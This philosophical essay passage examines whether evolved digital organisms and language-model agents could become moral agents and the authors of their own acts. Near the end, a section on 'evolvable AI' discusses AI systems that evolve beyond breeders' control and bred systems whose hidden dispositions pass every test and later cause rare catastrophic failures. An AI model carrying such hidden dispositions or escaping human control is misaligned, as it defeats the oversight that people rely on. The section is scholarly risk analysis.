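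Memory did little to increase sharing. Spronck and Berendsen suggest that agents moved around too much and died too soon to meet the same partners often. Reputation spreads information about past behavior more widely, but its effects depended on how agents gained or lost it. When one gift earned a permanent good reputation, sharing rose to 3.7%, but it varied so much between societies that some probably had hardly any. Stealing also remained common, perhaps because an agent could give once and then steal without losing its good reputation, much as a single donation could qualify a green beard for help in Avida. When one theft earned a permanent bad reputation, agents evolved rules for stealing from those with bad reputations. Stealing fell to less than half its original level, but sharing did not increase.

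Spronck and Berendsen call the mixture of actions in a society its "common moral sense", and conclude that ethical behaviour can evolve in the right circumstances. They observed that sharing can become more common and stealing less common, mostly under rather special settings.

### Does living close together help?

Spatial structure can favour cooperation because offspring usually stay near their parents, so helpers end up surrounded by other helpers. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, altruists form colonies, and the more altruistic colonies reproduce more often and die less often. In a representative run, selection through colony deaths favoured altruism in 72.6% of the intervals measured and opposed it in only 1%.

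Living close together isn't enough for cooperation to evolve, however. Avida's organisms also place their offspring in neighbouring cells, yet selection acted against donating to random neighbours. This is probably because neighbours in Avida compete for the same cells, so an organism that feeds a nearby relative is also helping a competitor.

Altruists can escape some competition by moving into new habitats. In *Altruists Proliferate Even at a Selective Disadvantage within Their Own Niche*, Wilder and Stanley (2015) used a mathematical model and simulations to study what happens if altruism makes a group more likely to discover an unoccupied niche, or way of life. Altruists can then become common across many niches even while losing ground within each one, as long as there are new niches to find.

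### Selection among language models

More recently, researchers have applied selection to agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of mostly human writing. These agents can discuss fairness and write strategies before any selection takes place. If they cooperate after ten generations, researchers have to determine how much of that tendency was already present at the start.

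*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donation game. In each generation, the more successful half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. The selection procedure was the same for all three models, so it can't by itself explain why their results differed. The models' training presumably affected the strategies they wrote and how they used the advice.

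Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that the population could have shifted even without selection, because a language model may tend to change strategies in a particular direction each time it writes a new one. Pilgrim and colleagues designed a control for this problem, though they studied arithmetic rather than cooperation. Each of their populations had 20 agents, which all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions, or system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created its replacement by rewriting a successful agent's prompt. The agents couldn't plan around the payment rules because they didn't know them and had no memory.

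In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, agents paid for each unit of text they produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In the control, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it may reflect a tendency of the model to write more elaborate prompts. If so, selection may not account for the whole rise to 94% in the first market.

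The second market also shows that selection can change a trait that nobody rewards or punishes. Wrong answers carried no penalty there, but agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately. Selection for something else could likewise make a population of language-model agents more or less helpful.

In other recent studies, even more of the cooperation comes from the models and the experimenters. In *CoopEval* (2026), populations shifted towards the language models that scored best in several games, and 90% to 100% of outcomes became cooperative. The researchers had supplied mechanisms to support this cooperation, such as contracts between players. Selection changed the proportions of existing models but produced no new behaviour.

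*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) builds on work in which language models wrote complete strategies that competed, and the more successful strategies were more likely to be copied. Cooperative strategies usually won when ChatGPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them. For newer models, the gap between the payoffs of aggressive and cooperative strategies ranged from 0.454 to 0.925 on the paper's index. Selection acts on payoffs like these, so its result depends partly on how well a model writes each kind of strategy.

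Agents in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) received no instructions about how to behave. When they competed to survive under moderate pressure, 9% to 14% of their actions were attacks, but the attacks stopped when they competed for mates instead. The paper attributes the agents' cooperation and aggression to what the models had learned in training, which it calls a "genetic memory" of human strategy. If that explanation is right, the agents behaved differently because the situation described to them had changed, which requires no selection.

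*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) directly compares language-model agents with simpler, rule-based ones. The rule-based agents copy the most successful strategies, with small mutations. The language-model agents propose rules for the group in ordinary language and vote on them. Whether a rule that benefits the group emerges depends on the model's biases and the wording of its prompts.

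Waibel and his colleagues' robots began with random connections, so the pattern of sharing they evolved can't have come from human examples. A donation game between language models, with a control like Pilgrim's, could show how much of a later change in cooperation was due to selection. Selection couldn't explain any generosity in the first generation. The most obvious explanation for that is the human writing the models learned from, along with any further training their makers gave them.

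## From helpful behaviour to acting for moral reasons

Selection can make organisms help one another without their understanding why help matters, as it did in Avida. But humans also descend from creatures that helped their kin without understanding why, and at some point our ancestors began to act for moral reasons. Gudmunsen thinks digital organisms could come to do so in the same way, and he divides the abilities involved into biological, psychological and conceptual capacities.

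Gudmunsen compares these capacities by the range and precision of the moral reasons an organism can respond to. Range is how many types of reason it can respond to, and precision is how finely it tells reasons apart. A minister who considers the separate interests of 50 million citizens is more precise than one who considers only the general interest of the country, but her range is no greater because the 50 million reasons are all of one type. His standard for a moral agent is the typical human, in both range and precision.

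### Bees, chimpanzees and humans

Biological capacities are fixed dispositions to help, and bees are the standard example. Worker bees share the food they gather, police one another and die defending the hive. Gudmunsen argues that a bee that stings an intruder responds to a moral reason, though very crudely, because most moral theories include some principle of making sacrifices to help others.

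This is generous to the bee, which presumably helps without any concern for the hive. Gudmunsen's fallback is that such dispositions could be a step towards moral agency even if they involve no response to moral reasons. In any case, a bee can't adapt them to a new situation. Selection could in principle add exceptions one at a time. But Gudmunsen thinks that even an "ultra-bee", with enough exceptions to match human behaviour, wouldn't be responsible for what it did, because it couldn't represent its own desires.

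Chimpanzees also have psychological capacities. They react with anger to cheating and with sympathy to injury, so they respond to more kinds of situation than bees do. They also seem to represent what other chimpanzees want, and they can be torn between two courses of action. The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes a chimpanzee who is about to eat the leaves on a branch when he notices an ally. He hesitates, then pushes a small bunch towards his friend with a stiff arm and his face turned away. Gudmunsen sees in such cases the beginnings of *normative guidance*, the capacity to settle a conflict between selfish and unselfish desires on principle. But self-restraint doesn't have to be moral. As Kitcher also points out, a chimpanzee may hold back only because it fears what the others will do.

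Conceptual capacities, which probably only humans have, let us state moral reasons, generalise them and revise them. A woman who believes that wellbeing is good, and that any being with interests is capable of wellbeing, can infer that she has some duty towards animals she has never met, without first feeling anything for them. If she can tell guilt from fear, she can also ask which is making her apologise. People can also change the practices they inherit, as when they come to see punishment as a way to reform offenders instead of getting even with them.

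### Where the scheme comes from

Gudmunsen draws mainly on the philosophers Kitcher and Richard Joyce, and also on the psychologist Michael Tomasello. All three think that simple helpful dispositions were central to the development of human morality, but they emphasise different things. Joyce thinks the bond between mother and child is enough to show that kin selection mattered, but that moral judgement needs concepts that depend on language. Kitcher focuses more on motives and on how an animal comes to control the selfish ones. Tomasello stresses cooperation towards shared aims, which requires an animal to keep track of what its partners intend.

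These differences would affect where researchers look for morality in a digital world. If Joyce is right, a population without language makes no moral judgements, however kind its members are. Kitcher's work suggests looking for organisms with conflicting desires, and Tomasello's suggests giving organisms tasks that none of them can do alone.

Many animals seem to belong somewhere between the bee and the human. The philosopher Mark Rowlands calls an animal a *moral subject* if it acts for moral reasons but isn't responsible for what it does. He finds the evidence for moral emotions strongest in social mammals, including elephants, dogs, rats and chimpanzees. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin describes a small monkey at the Zoological Gardens that was terrified of the baboon it lived with. When the baboon attacked their keeper, the monkey rushed in and the keeper got away. If the monkey acted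 out of concern for the keeper, it was a moral subject, but nobody would have blamed it for not helping.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to similar claims about apes. Gudmunsen suggests that such disagreements can be verbal, because anyone who reserves the term "moral reasons" for what humans respond to will deny that animals respond to them. But whether a motive can be an animal's *reason* if the animal can't step back and examine it is also a substantial question. People often help before they have time to think, and we still say that they acted for a reason. A critic could answer that these people, unlike the monkey, could have examined their motive.

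The category of moral subject is useful here because a digital organism could be a moral subject long before it was a moral agent. The sharer isn't a moral subject yet, since nothing in it represents the neighbour's survival as worth bringing about. A descendant would have a much better claim to being one if it learned to ignore false signals and found other ways to save a starving neighbour when it had no energy to give.

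### Gudmunsen's forecast

Gudmunsen thinks artificial life has a high chance of evolving responsiveness to moral reasons at about the level of chimpanzees, and a lower but "still significant" chance of reaching the human level. His forecast assumes open-ended evolution in a simulated world with features, such as climates and habitats, that keep changing which organisms do best, and with physics detailed enough for bodies to evolve from something like cells. Nobody has built such a world, so even the chimpanzee-level forecast depends on a breakthrough that may not come.

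Gudmunsen expects helpful dispositions to evolve easily, because kin selection works in Avida and cooperation is everywhere on Earth. He also claims that game theory proves cooperation to be adaptive in every world with evolutionary forces. This is false, since defection wins when strangers play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and Spronck and Berendsen's simulated societies were full of thieves. Gudmunsen says elsewhere that organisms won't evolve to cooperate in worlds where one can gain only if another loses. The experiments support the more modest claim that helping tends to evolve where Hamilton's rule is met, though researchers have usually supplied the option of helping.

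Mental representation is harder to evolve. Gudmunsen calls it a plausible bottleneck because an organism needs it to have emotions, to understand what others want and to follow a norm. Selection won't produce it if a reflex works just as well. Robots that evolved to mislead one another with lights, for instance, needed only reflexes. Representation would give organisms an advantage only in a world where simple reflexes regularly failed.

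He is somewhat reassured that many animals have psychological capacities. But most of the well-known examples are mammals, which inherited similar brains and habits of parental care from common ancestors, so they don't count as independent cases. Birds would be better evidence. Darwin repeats a report of Indian crows feeding blind companions, and argues that such cases are too rare for a special instinct to have developed. But the report is an anecdote, and a crow could feed a blind companion without any idea of what the companion wants.

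### Letting representation evolve or building it in

Gudmunsen offers two strategies for getting past the bottleneck. In the biological strategy, the designer builds a realistic world and waits for psychological capacities to evolve. Gudmunsen thinks they will if the simulation is realistic enough, without our having to understand how. But we don't know which features of the Earth mattered for their evolution, so "realistic enough" may only mean "realistic enough for these capacities to evolve". The strategy also needs enormous computing power and could still fail.

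The psychological strategy starts with organisms that can already represent things and relies on selection to adapt this ability to social use. It is more likely to work, but the designer has to decide what the organisms can represent, and she may choose badly. If she lets them represent rivals and food but not another organism's needs, they may evolve elaborate norms about property but none about kindness. Her choices could also make the organisms' actions less truly their own.

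### One success and no failures to compare

Conceptual language has evolved only once on Earth, as far as we know. The philosopher Kim Sterelny suggests that a more variable climate rewarded cooperation, Joyce suggests that larger groups needed language to maintain relationships, and Kitcher suggests that babies with bigger brains needed more care. Nobody can test which of these made the difference by comparing cases, because there is only one. Gudmunsen proposes that a designer could recreate such conditions to make conceptual language more likely to evolve, but he concedes that other species went through the same environmental changes without acquiring concepts.

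A single success also tells us very little about how likely success was. If it had never happened, nobody would be here to ask. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that 100 lineages of clever social animals each had an independent chance, p, of evolving conceptual language. Given that at least one succeeded, the probability that exactly one did is:

P(exactly one, given at least one) = 100p(1 − p)^99 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^100)

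This gives very different results for different values of p:

- If p is 1 in 10, the probability is about 0.03%.
- If p is 1 in 100, it is about 58%.
- If p is 1 in a million, it is more than 99.99%.

That we are the only species with language is therefore some evidence that the chance is not high, but we can't tell from it whether the chance is low or minute. Even as evidence against a high chance, it is weaker than it looks, since the first species with language may have prevented others from following. The difference between a low chance and a minute one matters a great deal in simulation. Someone who ran a thousand worlds could expect several successes if the chance per world were 1 in 100, but would almost certainly see none if it were 1 in a billion. Gudmunsen is right that nobody should count on conceptual capacities evolving, but nothing in the Earth's record supports calling the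 chance significant.

### Borrowing concepts from a language model

Gudmunsen proposes to get round the problem by evolving an organism at the level of a chimpanzee and joining it to a large language model. In one version, the language model puts the organism's decisions into words, draws general principles from them and feeds these back to the organism as new reasons. In the other, the designer extracts the part of the organism that responds to moral reasons, the "moral module", and implants it in an artificial agent that can already use language, to serve as the agent's conscience. To use the module in our world, the designer would also need a program that translates real situations into the terms of the simulation.

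Finding the module may be difficult. Gudmunsen acknowledges that a more complex world is more likely to produce the capacities he wants but also makes them harder to isolate, and that they may not form a separate part at all. The translation is also a problem, because a hungry child would have to be translated into a pattern of signals from the organism's world, and whoever wrote the translation program would decide what counted as hunger.

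A more serious problem is that the language model has already learned from human writing how to talk about right and wrong. If the combined system concludes that lying is wrong, the evolved organism may have contributed nothing to that conclusion. Gudmunsen answers a related worry, about the system's autonomy, by pointing out that people don't invent their own language either. But a child uses language to describe attachments and grievances of her own, and a language model can provide the moral opinion along with the words. To show that the evolved organism mattered, researchers would have to change it, keep the same language model, and find that the system reached different decisions.

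Language-model agents can start a simulation with moral dispositions already in place. In *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), they formed a simulated society of hunter-gatherers who could hunt together, share food, rob one another and have children. Each agent's instructions told it to care only about itself, about its family, about those who cared for others in return, or about everyone. Children inherited their parents' disposition without mutation. Over 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did badly, and agents that cared about everyone or about those who reciprocated had the most stable success.

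Selection determined which dispositions spread, but the researchers had written all four, and the agents could reason about morality from the start. Each agent's software also checked that its plans matched its assigned disposition. Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents were following instructions, and claim only that the results for the population were emergent. *Artificial Moral Cognition* uses evolution differently, combining evolutionary computation with neural networks to produce an agent that learns from patterns in data instead of following rules. If the data record human moral judgements, that agent's norms will also be ours. Norms independent of ours would have to come from organisms that evolved without our examples, and we might not recognise those norms as moral.

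### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably" acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He reasoned that social instincts are always present, whereas hunger and anger are brief and leave little impression afterwards. An animal that could remember its actions would therefore feel dissatisfied whenever it had followed a passing desire against its social instincts. Once the animals had language, the community could express its wishes, and habit would make each animal readier to obey them.

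But Darwin didn't expect every conscience to approve of the same things. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees do kill their brothers, and queens kill daughters that are rival queens. Darwin thought that creatures with these instincts and human intelligence would still have some sense of right and wrong.

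The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that human societies had often resorted to infanticide. This shows that intelligence doesn't always make customs gentler, but Sidgwick could still be right about what a bee would conclude if she thought about it for long enough. Frances Power Cobbe objected that Darwin had reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin replied that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of the community. That explains why the sisters kill their brothers, but it gives the brothers no reason to accept being killed.

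Whether the sisters' duty is a *moral* norm depends on what makes a norm moral. It works like one, since the sisters feel bound by it and would feel remorse if they broke it. But if a moral norm must take some account of everyone it affects, the duty does not qualify, because it ignores the brothers. In Gudmunsen's terms, the sisters respond to one moral reason, the good of the hive, but miss other moral reasons.

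He counts something as a moral reason if we would naturally describe it in moral terms and it could plausibly be part of a moral theory, and he relies on human theories to judge this. This creates a difficulty because he wants artificial moral agents largely for their non-human point of view, which could correct human biases. If an organism noticed a moral reason that every human had overlooked, we might well mistake its insight for a defect.

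### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A moral norm can be incorrect. Someone who believes that slavery is permissible, for example, has a false moral belief. If an evolved organism's beliefs about right and wrong can also be false, we need to know what would make them false.

According to *moral realism*, some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, even on reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that this view fits badly with evolution. Selection, she says, has greatly influenced what people value, but indirectly. It favoured animals that felt drawn to protect their young or to repay help, long before anyone could put such values into words. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, we might see nothing wrong with a male killing another male's offspring. Realists must then say whether this influence is connected to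 the moral truth.

If there is no connection, most of our values are probably wrong. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would reach Bermuda only by luck. The realist may answer that we can correct our values by thinking carefully. Street replies that we can assess a value only by relying on our other values, so if most of those are wrong, our corrections will be too.

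If there is a connection, the obvious proposal is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, but Street thinks this is bad science. People who felt they should repay help tended to do so, which brought them more help and more surviving children. This explains why the feeling spread, whether or not anyone really ought to repay help. By contrast, we have to mention the cliff to explain why it was useful to believe that there was one ahead.

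The sharer illustrates both kinds of explanation. Its record of which neighbours helped it has to be accurate, because a wrong entry wastes energy. Its rule of giving more to those neighbours spreads because organisms that follow it leave more copies, whether or not the rule is true. We can also examine the sharer's history far more completely than our own. A programmer could list everything in the simulated world that affected which organisms left copies, and the list would include no independent moral truth.

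Some realists would reply that moral facts are ordinary facts, perhaps about what makes lives go well, so they could be on the list under another name. Street argues that genuinely realist versions of this view face the same dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Even if he is right about humans, selection in a particular digital world might not produce attitudes that track moral facts, because it may favour quite different behaviour.

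### A society that deletes its members

Suppose a population of digital organisms has evolved language and moral concepts. Its members believe they must delete any member that uses more of the shared energy than it contributes. Members due for deletion agree, and the norm has been stable for thousands of generations.

A realist should say that there is a fact about whether the deletions are wrong, and that neither the organisms' agreement nor ours settles it. The deletions might not be wrong, since the principles that condemn killing people may not apply if the organisms feel nothing or if the others can restore a deleted member from a copy. But if the organisms' circumstances are comparable to ours, either they are mistaken or we are. It is hard for the realist to explain why the mistake isn't ours, given that selection shaped our values too.

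For a constructivist, moral truth depends on what agents value. In the version Street uses as an example, something is a reason for you if you would still judge it to be one after bringing your values into harmony with one another and with the facts. Deletion could then be a real duty for these organisms but wrong for us. They could also be mistaken about this duty, for example, if they believe in repaying past help but have never noticed that they delete the organisms that once kept them alive. Sidgwick's superior bee would be one that noticed this kind of conflict.

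If the organisms have noticed and still approve of the deletions, this constructivist has to say that they aren't making a mistake. She can oppose the deletions based on her own values, but she can't claim that the organisms already have reason to stop. Some constructivists follow Kant and avoid this result by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must, to be consistent, respect others who do. If that argument works, it would also apply to digital agents.

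Expressivists think that calling something wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than reporting a fact. Street leaves aside the best-known recent versions, by Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, but cites both for the idea that moral attitudes exist to connect situations with responses. An expressivist can therefore easily accept her account of evolution, and would count the organisms' norm as moral if it governed their actions and emotions as our moral norms govern ours.

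It doesn't follow that he must approve of it or call it true for them. When he says that the deletions are wrong, he is expressing his own opposition, and he can oppose them wherever they happen and whoever agrees to them. He can even say that they would still be wrong if he came to approve of them. Realists mainly challenge whether he is then entitled to say that the organisms are *mistaken*, and not merely different from him.

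### What agreement between runs would show

Gudmunsen expects all complex evolving systems to converge on cooperative behaviour that responds to moral reasons. Suppose he is right about one norm, and 950 of 1,000 simulated worlds evolve the belief that one ought to repay help. Those worlds may not be 950 independent pieces of evidence for that belief.

How far the agreement supports moral truth depends on how likely it would have been otherwise. The odds in favour of the hypothesis that selection tracks moral truth should change by this factor:

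P(agreement, if selection tracks moral truth) ÷ P(agreement, if selection only favours what pays)

If repaying help is advantageous in nearly all the worlds, agreement is very likely on both hypotheses. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, for example, the factor is only about 1.06, so someone who began with even odds would become just over 51% confident that selection tracks moral truth. The runs may also not be independent. If they use the same software, resources and kinds of mutation, a thousand runs may provide little more evidence than one. Varying those conditions can help. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, the most successful disposition differed between settings, and Zhou and colleagues attributed this mainly to how much effort agents needed to judge one another's morals. The selective advantage of a moral outlook can therefore change for reasons that seem unrelated to whether it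 is correct.

If many different simulated worlds produced the same norm, we would still learn something about the problems of living together. The convergence would resemble that of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved similar eyes separately because light behaves the same way for both. A realist who identifies moral facts with facts about successful cooperation would take the shared norm as evidence about morality. But she would need a separate argument that moral facts are facts of this kind, which she could not get from any number of simulation runs.

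It would be more surprising if societies that had evolved opposite norms under different pressures debated them and came to agree. Street holds that reflection can only test some values against others, which suggests that societies with very different values should usually reach different conclusions. If intelligent hive-bees and lions both gave up killing the young after long discussion, what had helped their ancestors survive and reproduce wouldn't explain the change. A realist could say that they had discovered a truth, and a Kantian constructivist that they had worked out what consistency requires of any agent. Researchers would first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as that killing the young no longer gave an advantage in either society, or that both had learned to argue from the same language model.

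## Whether evolved organisms are the authors of their acts

A digital organism might understand why it is wrong to let a neighbour starve, give away its energy for that reason, and still deserve no credit, because somebody built it to do so. When a man programs a drone to break a window, we blame the man and not the drone. An organism has *authorship* of an act when the act belongs to the organism rather than to its designer. Nobody writes an evolved organism's behaviour, but people write the world it evolves in, and often its first ancestor and its rewards.

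Gudmunsen treats authorship, which he calls autonomy, as one requirement for responsibility. He defines design as intentionally making or modifying a material so that it has a function, and the function must explain much of what the thing does. A scientist who alters one gene in a zygote (a fertilised egg) to protect the future child against cancer hasn't designed the child, because the change explains very little of what the child will do. Dogs are closer to the border, but he thinks breeders designed them, since selective breeding explains most of their behaviour. By that standard, researchers who breed organisms inside a computer are designing them too.

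### Diana and Ernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which zygote would grow into a person who will cause it, and assembles that zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later, the resulting person, Ernie, deliberates, judges it best to do what will cause the event, and does it. He is rational and has excellent self-control, and nobody forces him. In a later version, Diana plans everything Ernie does.

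Mele's zygote argument uses the case against *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true:

- Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
- Where responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any human zygote does in a deterministic universe.
- So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

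Compatibilists have two standard replies. The *hard-line* reply accepts that there is no difference between Ernie and ordinary people and concludes that he is as responsible as they are. The *soft-line* reply agrees that Ernie isn't responsible but finds a difference. Schlosser also rejects the argument's second premise in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*. Gudmunsen gives a soft-line reply, so he has to say what the difference is.

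The case is less fanciful for digital organisms than for people, because a programmer can know what an organism will do without Diana's powers of calculation. The programmer can run the world once, see what the organism does, and then repeat the run with the same *seed*, the number from which the computer generates its pseudo-random numbers.

### Finding the causal source of an act

Gudmunsen bases his answer on an account by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. An act has many causes, and its *causal source* is the one most strongly related to it. To find the source, we ask whether the act would vary with a given cause across many different background conditions.

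Suppose a woman decides to travel home and does. In all sorts of circumstances, she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. A friend's request might have influenced her, and a flat tyre might have stopped her, but neither is as reliably connected with her going home as her decision is, so her decision is the source of her going home. It would not be the source if a kidnapper had been determined to take her home whatever she decided.

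Designers are often like the kidnapper. An engineer designing a golf ball for use on the moon would choose a heavier material to keep the result much the same despite the weaker gravity. Similarly, what Ernie does depends reliably on what Diana wants, because she would have built a different zygote if she had wanted a different act, or if Ernie had been going to grow up somewhere else.

On this account alone, things that aren't agents can also take away responsibility. Hannah Tierney and David Glick describe a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is surely still responsible. Gudmunsen therefore limits his principle, Agentless Sources, to the actions of agents. Under this principle, an organism is not autonomous in an act, and cannot be responsible for it, if another agent's action is the causal source of that act.

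The other agent need not intend the act. Suppose Diana foresees that carrying the zygote will change Mary's values and cause her to do something twenty years later, but doesn't care about this. Gudmunsen thinks Diana has still manipulated Mary. He also accepts that an agent can lose authorship of some acts and keep authorship of the rest. Our parents may be the source of a few of our habits, but we are still responsible in general. Someone whom a cult has indoctrinated from birth may have lost authorship of too many acts to be responsible in general.

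### Why evolution can leave authorship intact

Humans crave sugar and salt because of our evolutionary history. Evolution isn't an agent, so according to Agentless Sources, the origin of the craving doesn't reduce our authorship when we act on it. Parents are agents, but deciding to conceive a child doesn't make them the source of what the child later does, because the random mixing of their genes breaks the connection.

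Evolution doesn't make an organism an author, though. The principle covers only what takes authorship away, and an organism must still have the other capacities that responsibility requires. Also, not everything that engineers call evolution qualifies. Gudmunsen thinks that engineers who use an evolutionary method to solve a problem they have set probably remain the source of what the resulting system does.

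He therefore wants organisms to evolve in the kind of world he assumed in his forecast, with a varied, changing environment and fine-grained physics. The environment keeps upsetting any stable balance between organisms, and the physics means they aren't limited to combinations of parts that a programmer has listed. He adds that the designers must not intervene. Each condition makes it harder for a designer's choices to determine what an organism will do.

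Somebody still has to design the starting point. Gudmunsen suggests either accepting the designer's influence as too weak to matter or letting an automatic process generate the worlds and the first organisms. If that process produced 10,000 worlds, he would pick one at random, because a designer who picked a world for its chances of evolving brains might be undermining the organisms' autonomy. This caution seems to go further than his principle requires. Whether a world contains brains may depend on the designer's choice, but that choice doesn't determine which of many possible things a creature with a brain does.

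### Organisms bred for helping

André and Nolfi rewarded their "Reciprocator" robots directly for helping. If they had rewarded the robots for avoiding their partners, the robots would presumably have evolved to do that instead, and small changes in the starting genomes would have made little difference. The researchers are the causal source of the helping, so the robots would not be its authors even if they had every other capacity of a moral agent.

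Waibel and colleagues never rewarded sharing for its own sake. Yet by changing the relatedness within groups and the fitness lost by sharing, they could make sharing common or rare, as Hamilton's rule predicts. By the test for a causal source, they therefore seem to be the source here too. This suggests that a reliable experiment is hard to combine with the organisms' authorship of their acts, because an experimenter wants her own choices to determine the result.

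Gudmunsen says much the same about Avida. Its organisms compete and mutate, but he thinks the designers' "causal fingerprints" are still visible on them, because the designers fixed the environment, the set of possible mutations and the problem the organisms had to solve. The EQU experiment supports him in part, since EQU evolved only when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions.

But more than half of the populations with all the rewards never evolved EQU, and the researchers' choices didn't determine which mutations would produce it in the others. An organism's act can be described as performing EQU, which depends heavily on the rewards, or as performing EQU with a particular set of instructions, which depends mostly on chance. Both descriptions are accurate, and the principle doesn't specify which to use.

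The parasites of Tierra are better candidates for authorship of their acts than organisms that evolved for a reward. Ray didn't ask for parasites, and they would have evolved whether or not he wanted them. But he did write the ancestor, and the first parasites were a single mutation away from it.

### Replicators without an ancestor

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, also removed the ancestor. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 characters. The programming language was an extension of Brainfuck, which has very few commands. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions, and some of these copied a character from one place to another.

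In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined the two strings of each pair end to end, and ran the result as a single program. It then cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup. Since instructions and data shared the same string, a program could rewrite itself or its partner. The researchers didn't score the programs or add new ones. A replicator, in the simplest case, is a program that overwrites whatever partner it meets with a copy of itself:

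S + F → 2S

Here S is the replicator and F is the other program, its "food". Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

The researchers tested whether a few replicators had been present in the random strings from the start. They stopped 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found a takeover in only three. When they placed one handwritten replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds 22% of the time, so replicators present from the start would often have been detected. In another test, they switched off mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, and takeovers happened in about half of the runs. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

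*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) revised this conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only once it had spread, whereas the new ones tested individual programs. The interacting soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Among purely random strings, the first appeared after 29 million, or after only 450,000 if about half of the characters were instructions. Random generation can therefore produce replicators at least as easily as interaction can, though a replicator still needs interaction to spread.

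Which explanation is right makes no difference to Agentless Sources, because neither chance nor interaction between random strings is an agent. The researchers' choice of programming language matters more. In a version of Forth, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds, while in another language, SUBLEQ, none appeared after billions of executions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues may therefore be the source of the replicators' existence. But they are not the source of what a particular replicator does, much as parents may be the reason a child exists without being the source of its acts.

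These replicators do little besides copy themselves, and their world lacks the varied environment and fine-grained physics that Gudmunsen asks for. It is fairly easy to set up a simulation in which replicators arise without a designer, but arising that way doesn't give them any of the capacities that would make authorship interesting.

### Breeding and ecosystems

A similar distinction appears in a debate about AI safety. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, humans define fitness and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. These correspond roughly to imposed and endogenous selection, but the paper's distinction also covers who controls reproduction. The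 philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how near the danger is, but he agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

If Agentless Sources is right, breeders would be the source of much of what their systems do, while systems that evolve in an ecosystem could author their own acts. The absence of a breeder would then both protect their authorship and make them dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, reports that he and his co-authors want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control, whereas Gudmunsen asks designers not to intervene.

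Breeders may also control less than they think. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a bred system passed every test and then did something terrible in a situation that nobody had tried, the breeders would have selected it with or without this hidden disposition, so the act wouldn't have depended on what they wanted. By Gudmunsen's principle, the worst failures of breeding might therefore be the acts that are most plausibly the system's own.

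Even if an evolved organism were the causal source of its acts, that wouldn't excuse its breeders. A woman who leaves her gate open is to blame when her dog bites a passer-by, though she never told it to bite. She can be negligent without being the causal source of the bite, and people who release an evolving system can be negligent in the same way.

Many systems will fall between the two scenarios, as Avida does. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say that it will be hard to use in governance without measurable thresholds. Agentless Sources also lacks a measurable threshold. An organism stops being responsible in general when other agents are the source of enough of its acts, but Gudmunsen doesn't specify how many are enough.

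### Does it matter whether a cause is an agent?

Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and John Martin Fischer all reject the idea behind the principle. Frankfurt holds that a person is responsible for acts whose motives he identifies with, however he came to have them: "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Watson sees no reason why another agent's purposes should threaten our freedom if natural causes can determine our acts just as fully without threatening it.

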